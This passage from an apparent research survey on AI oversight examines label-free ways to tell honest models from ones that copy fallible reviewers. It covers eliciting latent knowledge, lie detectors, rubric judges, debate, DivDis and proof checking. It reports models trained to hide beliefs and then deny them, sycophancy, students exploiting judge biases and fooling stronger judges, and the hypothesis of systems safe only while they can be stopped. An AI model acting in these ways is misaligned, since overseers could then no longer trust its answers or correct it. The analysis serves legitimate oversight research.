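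A checker's mistakes are also easier to undo. Once somebody corrects a faulty test, a computer can retest every stored program, just as it can recheck old proofs after a kernel fix.

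## Which oversight questions have no outside check?

Proof checkers and test suites work only where somebody can write a formal statement or specify the correct output, but people ask AI systems about many other things. The table below lists the best evidence for each of ten areas of oversight that does not come from the supervisor's own opinion. A tie counts as permanent if neither that evidence nor more labels would break it.

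| Area | Best available channel | Delay and cost | Typical tie | What stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Short once a formal proof exists | Transient | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program behaviour | Tests with known outputs | Seconds per test, plus the work of writing it | Transient | Behaviour on untested inputs |
| Absence of hidden flaws in code | Expert audits and attempted attacks; proofs for small parts | Weeks; far more for proofs | Mixed | Flaws of a kind nobody looked for |
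| Short-range forecasts | The outcome | Days to months; cheap | Transient | What would have happened otherwise |
| Medical advice | Randomised trials and patient records | Months to decades; expensive | Transient | What another treatment would have done for this patient |
| Scientific hypotheses | Experiments | Days to decades | Transient between named rivals | Rivals nobody has thought of |
| Quality of research | Replication and later use | Years | Mixed | How much an unexplored idea was worth |
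| Honest reporting of what a model knows | Activations, and questions with known answers | Days to weeks per model | Permanent from answers alone | Whether the model is honest where nobody can check |
| Moral and political judgment | Evidence about consequences; the views of those affected | Years, for consequences | Mixed | Whether any further fact exists |
| Safety of a first irreversible deployment | Trials that people can still stop | Months; the decisive outcome comes too late | Permanent before the decision | Behaviour once nobody can stop the system |

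### Placements open to dispute

Hidden flaws need a separate category from program behaviour, although both concern what a program does, because one failing input proves that a flaw exists but no number of passing inputs proves that there is none. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some code contains a deliberate flaw, and that an audit would find such a flaw 80% of the time. A clean audit lowers the probability to 8%. If the code's author uses knowledge of the auditors' methods to hide the flaw, the audit might find it only 20% of the time, and a clean audit would lower the probability only to 26%. But a formal proof can rule out every flaw of the kinds its statement covers, which is why the table entry is "mixed".

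Medical advice usually rests on a claim about a kind of patient, and a trial can test such a claim, so the underdetermination is transient. Many of these claims remain unsettled because trials are expensive and slow. The underdetermination is permanent only for individual patients, because we never see how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment.

The last row is the most contestable. It compares the hypothesis that a system is safe with the hypothesis that it is safe only as long as people can switch it off. Both predict good behaviour in every trial that people can stop, so the likelihood ratio of those trials is 1. Engineers routinely launch new rockets after testing only the parts, which they can do because a valve cannot respond to whether a launch is real. Some models do respond to signs that they are being tested, so the rocket example does not automatically apply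 to them. The tie would become transient if somebody could show that a given system cannot tell a stoppable trial from a situation in which people cannot stop it, or could read from its activations what it would do in that situation.

### Two reporters in more detail

Honest reporting is difficult because labels are unavailable in the cases where the answers would be most useful. In a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault, Christiano and colleagues contrasted two reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe. The two agree on every scene that people can judge correctly.

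They describe the difference using Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor and the person each have one, with different variables. The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator ignores those points and runs the person's network, so its answer doesn't use anything the predictor's network records about a tampered camera.

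More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a system that searches for plans that look good may find one that fools all the cameras. They evaluated proposals with a game in which a "builder" suggests a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation where it fails. One such situation is enough to reject the strategy, so their counterexamples show that a strategy could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

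Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals from a contest to solve the problem. One was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. Two situations can look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, but the direct translator does not. However, a reporter could earn this reward by letting the theft change its answer to some trivial question, while still answering as a person would about the diamond. To exclude that, the reward would have to specify which answers should change, and nobody can provide those labels.

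### An impossibility result and its conditions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, and opening the vault doesn't by itself show whether the reporter was honest. The paper proves that truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, so rewarding truthful answers is a sensible way to encourage honesty wherever somebody knows the truth.

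Their main results concern "robustly capable" students, meaning students that would earn the highest possible expected reward under any change to their environment.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the student could learn to predict, every robustly capable student ends up giving the evaluator's answers.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable students may produce one that gives the evaluator's answers.

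Their example of the second case is an engineer who labels all the code correctly during training but would miss subtler flaws later.

The first result is consistent with the experiments in which students outdid their supervisors, because those students failed to reproduce some of the supervisor's errors and so did not earn the highest possible reward. No real student is robustly capable in this sense. The second result covers only "indifferent" strategies. It does not apply to a strategy that favours honest students for some reason other than their answers in training, such as their activations or a helpful prior. The theorem rules out certainty about honesty from behaviour alone, and the table's entry for honest reporting assumes the same.

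Friedl and colleagues also assume that the student and the developers divide the world into the same variables. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies translation between different world models as the core difficulty. If a student's concepts don't match ours, some of our questions may have no honest answer, just as "is it east of here?" has no answer at the North Pole.

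### Searching for truth without labels

One response is to do without the supervisor and look for a pattern in the model that behaves as truth should. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested such a method on a task that pretrained models do much better than people. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on true labels, while human annotators reached about 60%.

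But truth isn't the only property that a statement has and its negation lacks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested such methods on public statements rated for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning, even when prompted for accuracy. They did no better when the task was to judge comments for a fault less conspicuous than toxicity. Neither training on easy questions with known answers nor combining several methods reliably solved the problem.

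For some of these methods, Canavan and colleagues also had to decide which end of the scale meant "true". They chose the end that scored better, but computing that score requires true labels. This is the mirror-image problem again, so even a method that finds the right property needs at least a little outside information before anyone can use it.

### Telling the student how good its evaluator is

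In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the fallible evaluator but describe its weaknesses to the student. They label each training prompt with how reliable the feedback is. After training, they use a label that describes a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping that the student will extrapolate.

In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned s points, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. With a label for a perfectly strict evaluator, the rate of wrongly accepted answers averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Shuffled labels brought no improvement. The model learned to use the label in six of nine training runs and stayed as sycophantic as before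 in the other three.

The labels helped by breaking a tie between "always agree with the user" and "tell the truth". If s is spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. Without labels, the two policies have the same expected reward, and the student's existing habit of agreeing decides between them. With labels, the student can learn that honesty earns more whenever s is below 1. This worked only because somebody knew how easily the evaluator was swayed on each item. Reviewers may lack that knowledge. For example, a reviewer who has never heard of a drug interaction can't attach a label warning of it.

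### Can a lie detector settle it?

Other evidence might show whether a model is honest when its answers can't. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors. Two used the model's activations, one used the probabilities it gave to yes-or-no answers, and one was a language model that read its written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

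When a prompt told the models to lie, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81–0.85. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide a belief. One model, which believed the user was a woman, used the feminine form when translating a sentence about being pleased into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. On these 13 models, the same detectors scored 0.50–0.65. The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose hidden beliefs showed in their reasoning.

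When a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and equal error rates clears an answer, it multiplies the odds that the answer is honest by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Getting from even odds to 95% confidence takes a factor of 19. Five such detectors would be enough if they all cleared the answer and their errors were independent. Running one detector five times would not be enough, because its errors would not be independent from run to run.

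Cooney and colleagues point out that the tests are also circular. Testing a lie detector requires known lies, but we need some way to detect a model's lies to know that it believes the opposite of what it says. They therefore worked with models whose beliefs were visible somewhere. They also surveyed earlier models trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so it is unclear what earlier detectors were detecting. The evidence leaves out the models that matter most, highly capable ones that hide a goal everywhere, for the same reason that studies with planted errors leave out unrecognised errors.

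### Who is right about a rejected paper?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of new data differs from the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. They handled the engineering almost unaided, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results at 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

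Parts of these verdicts can be checked without relying on anyone's judgment. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine. In the second paper, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no signal of that type could. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Readers can see for themselves that the conclusion doesn't follow, and a single working detector based on such a signal would refute it.

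The verdicts on originality and significance are harder to check. The graders had spent months on their own approach to the same question and knew that an AI system had written the paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both facts could have biased the grades, and that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, which makes an unlucky run less likely but doesn't test whether the graders shared a bias.

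Automatic reviewers are not much help yet. The agents' reviewer, a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later raised. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything, whose verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 1, would have given the same verdicts. Giving the agents' reviewer good papers in the same format would show whether it rejects those too.

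Human reviewers don't provide a firm standard either. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. (These figures are consistent if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers.) One committee's verdict of "barely acceptable" is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality. The agents' papers were far enough below the acceptance threshold that this noise probably doesn't explain the result.

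Over several years, replication can show whether a finding holds, and other researchers' work can show whether it was useful, so much of the underdetermination about research quality is transient. But acceptance itself affects the outcome. Researchers read and build on the papers that reviewers accept, so an accepted paper may become important partly because it was accepted, and nobody finds out what a neglected paper might have led to. Court records have the same gap when a judge sees outcomes only for the defendants he releases.

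### A hidden fact, no fact, or a fact about the person asked

Suppose a treatment would give an elderly patient about two more months of life, with constant nausea. An AI system advises accepting the treatment, and 60 out of 100 reviewers approve of the advice. There are at least three ways to understand the split.

- There is a right answer, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding it.
- The reviewers weigh comfort and length of life differently, and nothing makes one weighting correct.
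- The right answer depends on what this patient wants.

All three are compatible with 60 approvals, but they give the approvals a very different meaning. On the first view, if the reviewers err independently, the result favours "accept" over "refuse" by

(0.6/0.4)⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1.

On the second view, the split is evidence only about the reviewers, and on the third, the hospital asked the wrong people.

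In the first situation, there is a fact about the answer, and if the evidence can't settle it, the answer is underdetermined. The second situation is indeterminacy, where there is no fact to settle. Quine drew this distinction for translation. He held that two ways of translating a language could fit everything its speakers do and still disagree, and that no further fact would then make one of them correct. Philosophers call the third situation response-dependence because somebody's response is part of what makes the answer true.

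More labels can give us some evidence about which situation we are in. If reviewers change their answers at random from week to week, error is a good explanation. If the same 60 of 100 reviewers always approve, a stable difference in values looks more likely. But a moral realist, who thinks moral facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, can say that the other 40 are consistently mistaken. More labels would not help us decide between that view and the view that there is no fact, and it is hard to think of any other observation that would.

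Evidence can still help with some moral and political questions. People who disagree about a minimum wage often disagree about how many jobs it would eliminate, which researchers can study. The patient's doctors can find out how severe the nausea usually is. Answering these factual questions may reduce disagreement considerably, and only the disagreement that remains raises the problem of indeterminacy.

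In one test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, and wanted methods to give the political claims intermediate truth scores. That is reasonable for spotting false confidence, but a score of one half is ambiguous. It can mean that the answer is unknown, as with the claim that a coin hidden under a cup shows heads, where lifting the cup would move the score to 0 or 1. It can also mean that the claim has no truth value, in which case no observation should move the score. Some claims about what ought to be done, such as that nobody should torture children for fun, hardly deserve an intermediate score.

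Personal taste is the easiest case for an overseer. If the question is whether a reader likes a poem, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the reader would give" are very nearly the same rule, so it hardly matters which one a model learns. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun, because an imagined reader likes the sun. The method failed on this task, as intended, because nothing in a pretrained model could reveal this reader's preference, though a few labels from the reader would.

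A reader's approval of a poem can differ a little from their enjoyment of it, because people can misjudge what they will enjoy or answer carelessly when tired. A larger problem arises if the student trained on those approvals also chooses what the reader sees. It could earn approval by finding poems that suit the reader, or by gradually changing the reader's taste to suit the poems it finds easiest to write, and later approvals would look the same in both cases. The reader's earlier judgments, if somebody kept them, could reveal that the reader's taste had changed, but not whether it had changed for the worse.

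### Training on rubrics and model judges

Developers who lack a reference answer often use another language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria to check one by one. For an answer about medication, the criteria might be that it names the drug interaction, gives a dose and tells the patient whom to contact. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be bad advice.

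Gupta and Joshi report evidence of both. A weak judge of medical answers credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones. For science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. During medical training, more of the student's reward came from the judge's mistakes over time, and the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge prevented this. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric was rewarding the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi measured all these errors against the opinions of other language models, so the true figures could be different if the models share mistakes.

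Students also discover weaknesses that nobody meant to reward. In another study, experimenters deliberately gave judges eight biases, and students exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Even a judge given the right answer can be vulnerable. One such judge tended to accept responses that only started as if they were going to reason, and eventually 94% of its student's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:".

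That failure is easy to spot, but a more capable judge may hide the problem instead of solving it. Students trained with judges that reason before answering learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the experimenters used as their standard. They reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark, and someone who saw only that number would have concluded that they wrote very well. In a different experiment, however, an auditing agent that did not see the judge flagged all six training runs that had gone wrong.

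In one comparison, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the student worse than it started, and those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Accuracy does not reliably predict how good the student will be, though. A judge that used a checklist trained better students than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test.

### Splitting a question into checkable parts

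Task decomposition applies the idea behind rubrics to the question itself. We divide the problem into smaller questions rather than asking a supervisor to judge a long answer. AI assistants answer the smaller questions, and we divide again until each piece is simple enough for the supervisor to check. A reviewer who can't assess a treatment plan may be able to check whether one drug blocks a particular enzyme.

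Splitting a question into small pieces assumes that the supervisor can judge each piece and that correct pieces add up to a correct answer. If an answer depends on 50 pieces, and each is independently right 98% of the time, all of them are right only 36% of the time. The split can also leave out something important. Ten drugs may each be safe alone, but they form 45 pairs, and somebody has to think to check them. If three of the drugs are dangerous only when all three are taken together, checking every pair will not reveal the danger.

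Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to avoid checking every piece. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Ideally, an opponent points out the weakest step in an argument, so the judge has to examine only that one. If one step in a 1,024-step argument is false, the opponent can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has a single step to check.

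Debate works only if the opponent can find the false step. Debate researchers worry about obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain an error that neither side can locate. The judge must also recognise the error when the opponent points it out, and must not be swayed more by the debaters' skill than by the evidence. And the debaters must not share a false belief. If neither knows that two drugs interact, neither will mention it. Debate helps the judge learn what the debaters know, but it produces no new evidence about patients.

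Some of the strongest experimental support for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). Two language models that had read a story argued over questions about it in front of judges who had not read it. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. However, the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so the debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story. The result is therefore good evidence that debate can direct a judge to a decisive check that already exists, but weaker evidence that it helps with questions such as whether a paper is important, where debaters have nothing comparable to quote.

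The main evidence against relying on debate is the study of four oversight games, including debate, in which every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. The agents that wrote the rejected NeurIPS papers had a related difficulty. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts considered decisive, but listed them among many minor complaints, so somebody still had to recognise how much they mattered. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

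## What can be done about a tie that cannot be broken?

An overseer has to find a tie before doing anything about it, and a single trained model's answers don't show whether a different rule would have fitted the training labels equally well. One way to find ties is to train several models that fit the same labels but differ as much as possible on other items, and then look at where they disagree.

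### Training models to disagree

Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. Lee, Yao and Finn point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that a classifier trained on these X-rays may learn to detect the drain, and then do badly on untreated patients. Training several classifiers in the usual way often fails to reveal this, because they all tend to rely on the most conspicuous feature.

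Their method, DivDis, pushes the classifiers apart. Suppose every labelled picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so that the animal and the background predict the labels equally well. The method then works like this:

1. Build one network with a shared body and two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answers.
2. Train every head to reproduce the labels.
3. At the same time, show the heads unlabelled pictures from the setting where the model will work, including some cows on sand, and penalise the heads if one head's answers predict another's.
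4. Rank the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree, and get the true labels of the top few.
5. Keep the head that got the most of those right.

The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between two heads' answers a and b,

I = Σ p(a, b) · ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. If each head says "cow" half the time and the two always agree, I is ln 2, or 0.69. If their answers are independent, I is zero. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always said the opposite of another would still be looking at the same feature. Mutual information is 0.69 in that case too, so the penalty discourages it.

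In tests where a misleading feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis did better with four true labels from the new setting than two standard methods did with 128. Lee and colleagues also suggest highlighting the parts of a picture that each head relies on. A radiologist who saw that one head relied on the drain could reject that head without any new labels.

The method is harder to use when the supervisor makes mistakes. Suppose one head learns to give true answers about drugs and another learns to give the answers the reviewer would approve. If the reviewer then labels the questions on which they disagree, the second head will match the labels every time. Mistakes also cause a problem in step 2. If the reviewer got 10% of the training labels wrong, a head that gives true answers will disagree with those labels, and training will push it towards copying the reviewer. The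 overseer could accept heads that disagree with 10% of the labels, but many bad rules would also pass. Even the best head may be wrong, because the heads may not have learned the right rule at all.

### Spending a check where the rivals disagree

Suppose two rules for answering drug questions agree on 95 of every 100 questions, and finding the true answer to one question takes a day's work. If we check questions at random, it takes an average of 20 days' work to reach one on which the rules differ, and there is a 36% chance that the rules agree on all of the first 20. Every check is informative if we choose only questions on which the rules differ.

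The ratio of random to targeted checks needed is the same if the checks are sometimes wrong. If checks are right 90% of the time, each targeted check multiplies or divides the odds between the rules by 9. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the better rule pass 100 to 1 once favourable checks outnumber unfavourable ones by three. That takes an average of 3.75 targeted checks, or 75 random ones. Disputed questions may be unusually hard to check, but targeting them still takes less work overall unless each one takes more than 20 times as much work as a random question.

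Targeted checks can't find errors the two rules share. If both rules give the same wrong answer to 3 of the other 95 questions, a random check has a 3% chance of exposing one of those errors. An overseer who suspects that nobody has thought of the right rule should therefore keep some checks for random questions.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained student models on mathematics by rewarding them for giving their own most common answers, a method that tends to end in collapse. The researchers supplied true answers for 20% of the problems during training and compared ways of choosing those problems.

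They measure a true answer's value by how much it would change the training signal. Suppose a student answers a problem eight times. Five responses give the same wrong answer, two give the right one and one gives something else. Rewarding the most common answer reinforces the five wrong responses and discourages the two right ones. Knowing the true answer would reverse both effects. To get each response's training signal, the method subtracts the average reward of the eight and divides by their standard deviation. The distance between the eight signals with the true answer and the eight without it is 5.3. If the two right responses had been wrong as well, all eight would earn zero under the true answer. The true answer would then cancel a bad training signal without providing a good one, and the distance would be 2.8.

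Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so an overseer cannot use it to decide which answers to obtain. The practical version of the method predicts the distance from the length of the student's responses, how much those responses agree, and the student's activations. It also drops problems whose most common answer looks unreliable if the budget doesn't cover them. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

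| Source of the training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Most common answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for 20%, chosen by how much the student's answers varied | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| The practical method, with 20% true answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
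| True answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Giving true answers for a random fifth of the problems hardly helped, and those runs still collapsed. The practical method avoided collapse and closed most of the gap with full labelling on the smallest and largest models. But it both chooses which problems get true answers and drops doubtful ones, so its lead over random labelling doesn't show how much the choice of problems contributes. Choosing by the actual distance tests this more cleanly because it drops no problems. It gained about 3 points over random choice on the 4B model and 4 on the 8B model, but nothing on the smallest.

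Dropping problems also seems to help. Wang and colleagues' comparison models did better when trained on the purchased answers alone than when also trained on the unchecked majority answers, which were often wrong.

### One proof per problem

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean as the outside check. The student answers each problem eight times, software translates the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement, and Lean tries to verify it. If Lean succeeds, the responses that gave that answer earn a reward. Checking only the most common answer saves a lot of computing, although every problem still gets a check.

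Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks after this training, compared with 35.56 after training on true answers. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed the checks were right, mainly because the translation into Lean can go wrong.

When Lean finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the software may have failed to translate or prove a correct answer. The researchers compared several ways of handling these cases.

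| Reward when Lean finds no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the most common answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| For a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| None | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Mainly for the more popular of the other answers | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| *No Lean check: always for the most common answer* | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| *No Lean check: always for the true answer* | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

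Chen and colleagues conclude from the top row that rewarding an unproved majority is worse than never using Lean. I doubt this, because the two procedures, as the paper describes them, give identical rewards. In both, the most common answer earns a reward whether or not Lean proves it. Yet their scores differ by more than 4 points for one model and more than 7 for another, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps chance variation between runs or the point at which training stopped. Differences of a point or two in this table are therefore weak evidence, and so is the similarity of 35.40 and 35.56. The better evidence is that training with proof checking came close to training with true answers on all three models.

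Even a poor checker can help if the overseer doesn't treat its verdicts as decisive. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a checker whose approvals were right only 25–39% of the time. Giving approved answers extra weight in the student's vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the answers the checker rejected made results worse.

Trusted checks can also be too infrequent. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training collapsed unless an accurate verifier scored every second step. The faulty verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and the student kept using the word even when the two verifiers alternated, so the faulty verifier came to accept every response. Because training compares responses to the same problem, the student could not learn from steps where all responses received the same reward, and it learned only from those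 the accurate verifier scored.

These results all come from mathematics, where somebody could have supplied every true answer. They also rely heavily on one family of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 verifier-error studies that train a model, and 44 of them use Qwen. In the experiments with Lean, the Llama model gained the least from the proof check.

### Deciding while the tie remains

None of this helps if nobody has a trusted check. In the earlier example, a drug combination is either safe or dangerous in a way the reviewer always misses, and a doctor might have to treat a patient today without any records of earlier cases.

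If the overseer has trained rival models, the student can abstain whenever any of them disagrees with it, since detecting a disagreement doesn't require knowing the truth. The student would leave 5% of questions unanswered with one rival that agrees with it on 95% of them, but about 40% with ten rivals that each disagree with it on an independent 5%. Even when the student abstains, the doctor still has to decide, because the patient will either take the drugs or not.

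A developer can abstain during training too, by giving no reward when nothing confirms an answer. In the Lean experiments, this beat ordinary majority voting for two of the three models and roughly matched it for the third.

Another option is to report both answers and what each depends on. The student might say that the combination is safe if the standard list of interactions is complete, but could cause bleeding if the list omits a particular enzyme. A pharmacist who reads this may know something that the student's overseer doesn't, in which case the tie was permanent only for the overseer. But if the student reports every rival that fits the labels, it will include absurd ones alongside serious ones. To leave out the absurd ones, the student has to judge which rivals are plausible, and it can't learn that from the labels.

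The doctor could also choose a treatment that is tolerable either way. Suppose the combination is worth 10 points to the patient if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and an older drug is worth 7 in both cases. If the probability of danger is p, the combination is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p,

which is more than 7 only if p is below about 2.7%. The reviewer's labels leave p wherever the doctor's prior put it. But the doctor doesn't need an exact figure. If every sensible estimate lies between 5% and 40%, people can disagree about the danger and still agree on the older drug.

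A doctor who wanted to avoid using probabilities could choose the treatment with the better worst outcome, which is −100 for the combination and 7 for the older drug. This rule works badly if the list of hypotheses is open. Anyone can add the hypothesis that the older drug will kill this patient through some unknown mechanism, and the rule would then favour the combination without any new evidence. To exclude far-fetched hypotheses, the doctor has to judge how plausible they are, which requires a prior.

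Sometimes a cautious action also produces evidence. A low dose with weekly blood tests might reveal the danger before it becomes serious. If so, the tie was permanent only for a doctor who had to choose between a full dose and nothing.

When the decision does depend on the prior, the overseer can at least choose the prior openly, by writing down the probability, who chose it and the value at which the decision would change. Others can then dispute it. If nobody chooses a prior, the student's architecture and pretraining determine it, and people may not notice that there was a choice to make.

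### Is the simpler rule a better bet?

People often recommend simplicity as a prior. One precise version gives each rule a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If a predictor averages the predictions of all the rules using these weights, its total log score over any amount of data is at most about L bits worse than that of a rule of length L. So if the right rule takes 20 bits, the predictor scores at most about 20 bits worse in total than if it had known the rule in advance. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

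The standard objection comes from no-free-lunch theorems, which state that a learning method that beats chance on some possible truths must do worse than chance on others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an unknown function f that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. We observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit, exactly one nineteenth give each possible value of f(0).

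Most people would guess that f(x) = x. But the rule

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with the result replaced by its remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9. One might defend the straight line by saying that it comes from a family of only 361 lines, while the rival comes from a family of 130,321 cubics, so finding a cubic that fits is less impressive. However, the rival also belongs to a smaller family, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², which has 361 members as well. Preferring the family of lines to that one is part of the prior.

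Appealing to simplicity doesn't avoid this, because the length of a rule's description depends on the language. Given any prior, we can design a code that gives the most probable rules the shortest descriptions, and in that code the prior is a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore propose favouring accessible rules, meaning those with short descriptions given everything we already have. For example, someone who has memorised *Hamlet* can reproduce it from the title, while most people would need the whole text. They prove that no other predictor can do much better than one built on this preference unless its code contains information about the data that we lack, but they do not claim that a predictor built on this preference will be accurate.

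The no-free-lunch argument assumes that all functions are equally likely. That assumption is also a prior, and under it nobody could ever learn anything. The argument therefore shows only that a preference for simple rules can't come from the observations, not that the preference is unreasonable.

Preferring simpler rules raises more specific problems for a student with a fallible supervisor. Suppose that "give the true answer" is 10 bits shorter than "give the answer the reviewer would approve". The prior odds for the truthful rule are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. In the earlier example, each of the reviewer's mistakes multiplied the odds of copying by 9. At that rate, four mistakes would make copying the more probable rule.

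The truthful rule may not be shorter, either. For a student that starts from nothing, it would have to include pharmacology that the reviewer doesn't know, while the copying rule would need only the reviewer's beliefs and habits. A pretrained student may already represent both, so each rule might need only a short pointer to the right part of what the student has learned. Nobody knows which pointer would be shorter. The guarantee about total loss doesn't help, because it covers only data that the predictor eventually sees. If all the labels come from the reviewer, it guarantees only good predictions of what the reviewer will say.

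### Accepted principles, and principles we could revise

Laudan's 1990 appeal to accepted principles of reasoning also works against the no-free-lunch argument. The Quinean reply that we could revise those principles applies here too.

I think both are right, as far as they go. Being able to revise a principle is not a reason to revise it now. A doctor can ignore the hypothesis that a drug will become poisonous next Tuesday without proving that induction works. But Laudan's argument breaks a tie only if accepted principles favour one side, and they don't clearly favour the truthful rule over the copying rule. Students often learn their teachers' mistakes along with everything else, and the hypothesis that a model has done so is not strange or contrived.

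An overseer can also test a principle, such as simplicity, on ties that later evidence has broken. If the simpler rule was right in 80 of 100 such cases, the overseer would have a reason to prefer the simpler rule in the next case of the same kind. Using the principle on a tie that no evidence can break requires assuming that this tie resembles those 100.

### Do good habits carry over?

Developers make a similar assumption when they train a model on problems with checkable answers and hope that it will also reason carefully about problems without them. Some evidence suggests that training on one subject improves performance in others. Chen and colleagues trained models only on mathematics problems and also tested them on programming, general knowledge and following instructions. After training with Lean, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 4.6 to 14.7 on a programming test and from 44.0 to 50.0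 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But Llama's score for following instructions fell from 54.4 to 50.1.

Better rewards may not have caused the gains. On the same programming test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.8 after training on true answers and 22.0 after training with the version that rewarded a random answer whenever Lean found no proof. If the gains came from learning to reason correctly, the more accurate rewards should have produced larger ones. The training may mainly have taught the model to format its answers so that the test could read them.

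Harm can carry over to other tasks too. Gupta and Joshi report that a small Llama model's score on a separate set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with uncorrected verifier errors.

All these scores come from tests with known answers, as any such score must. Suppose one student reasons honestly about everything, while another reasons honestly only about questions that somebody could check and otherwise writes whatever the reader will like. Both will do well on mathematics, programming and any other checkable subject the developer holds back from training, so the likelihood ratio of all those results is 1. Honest reasoning and checkable questions always occur together in the evidence, like the cows and the grass.

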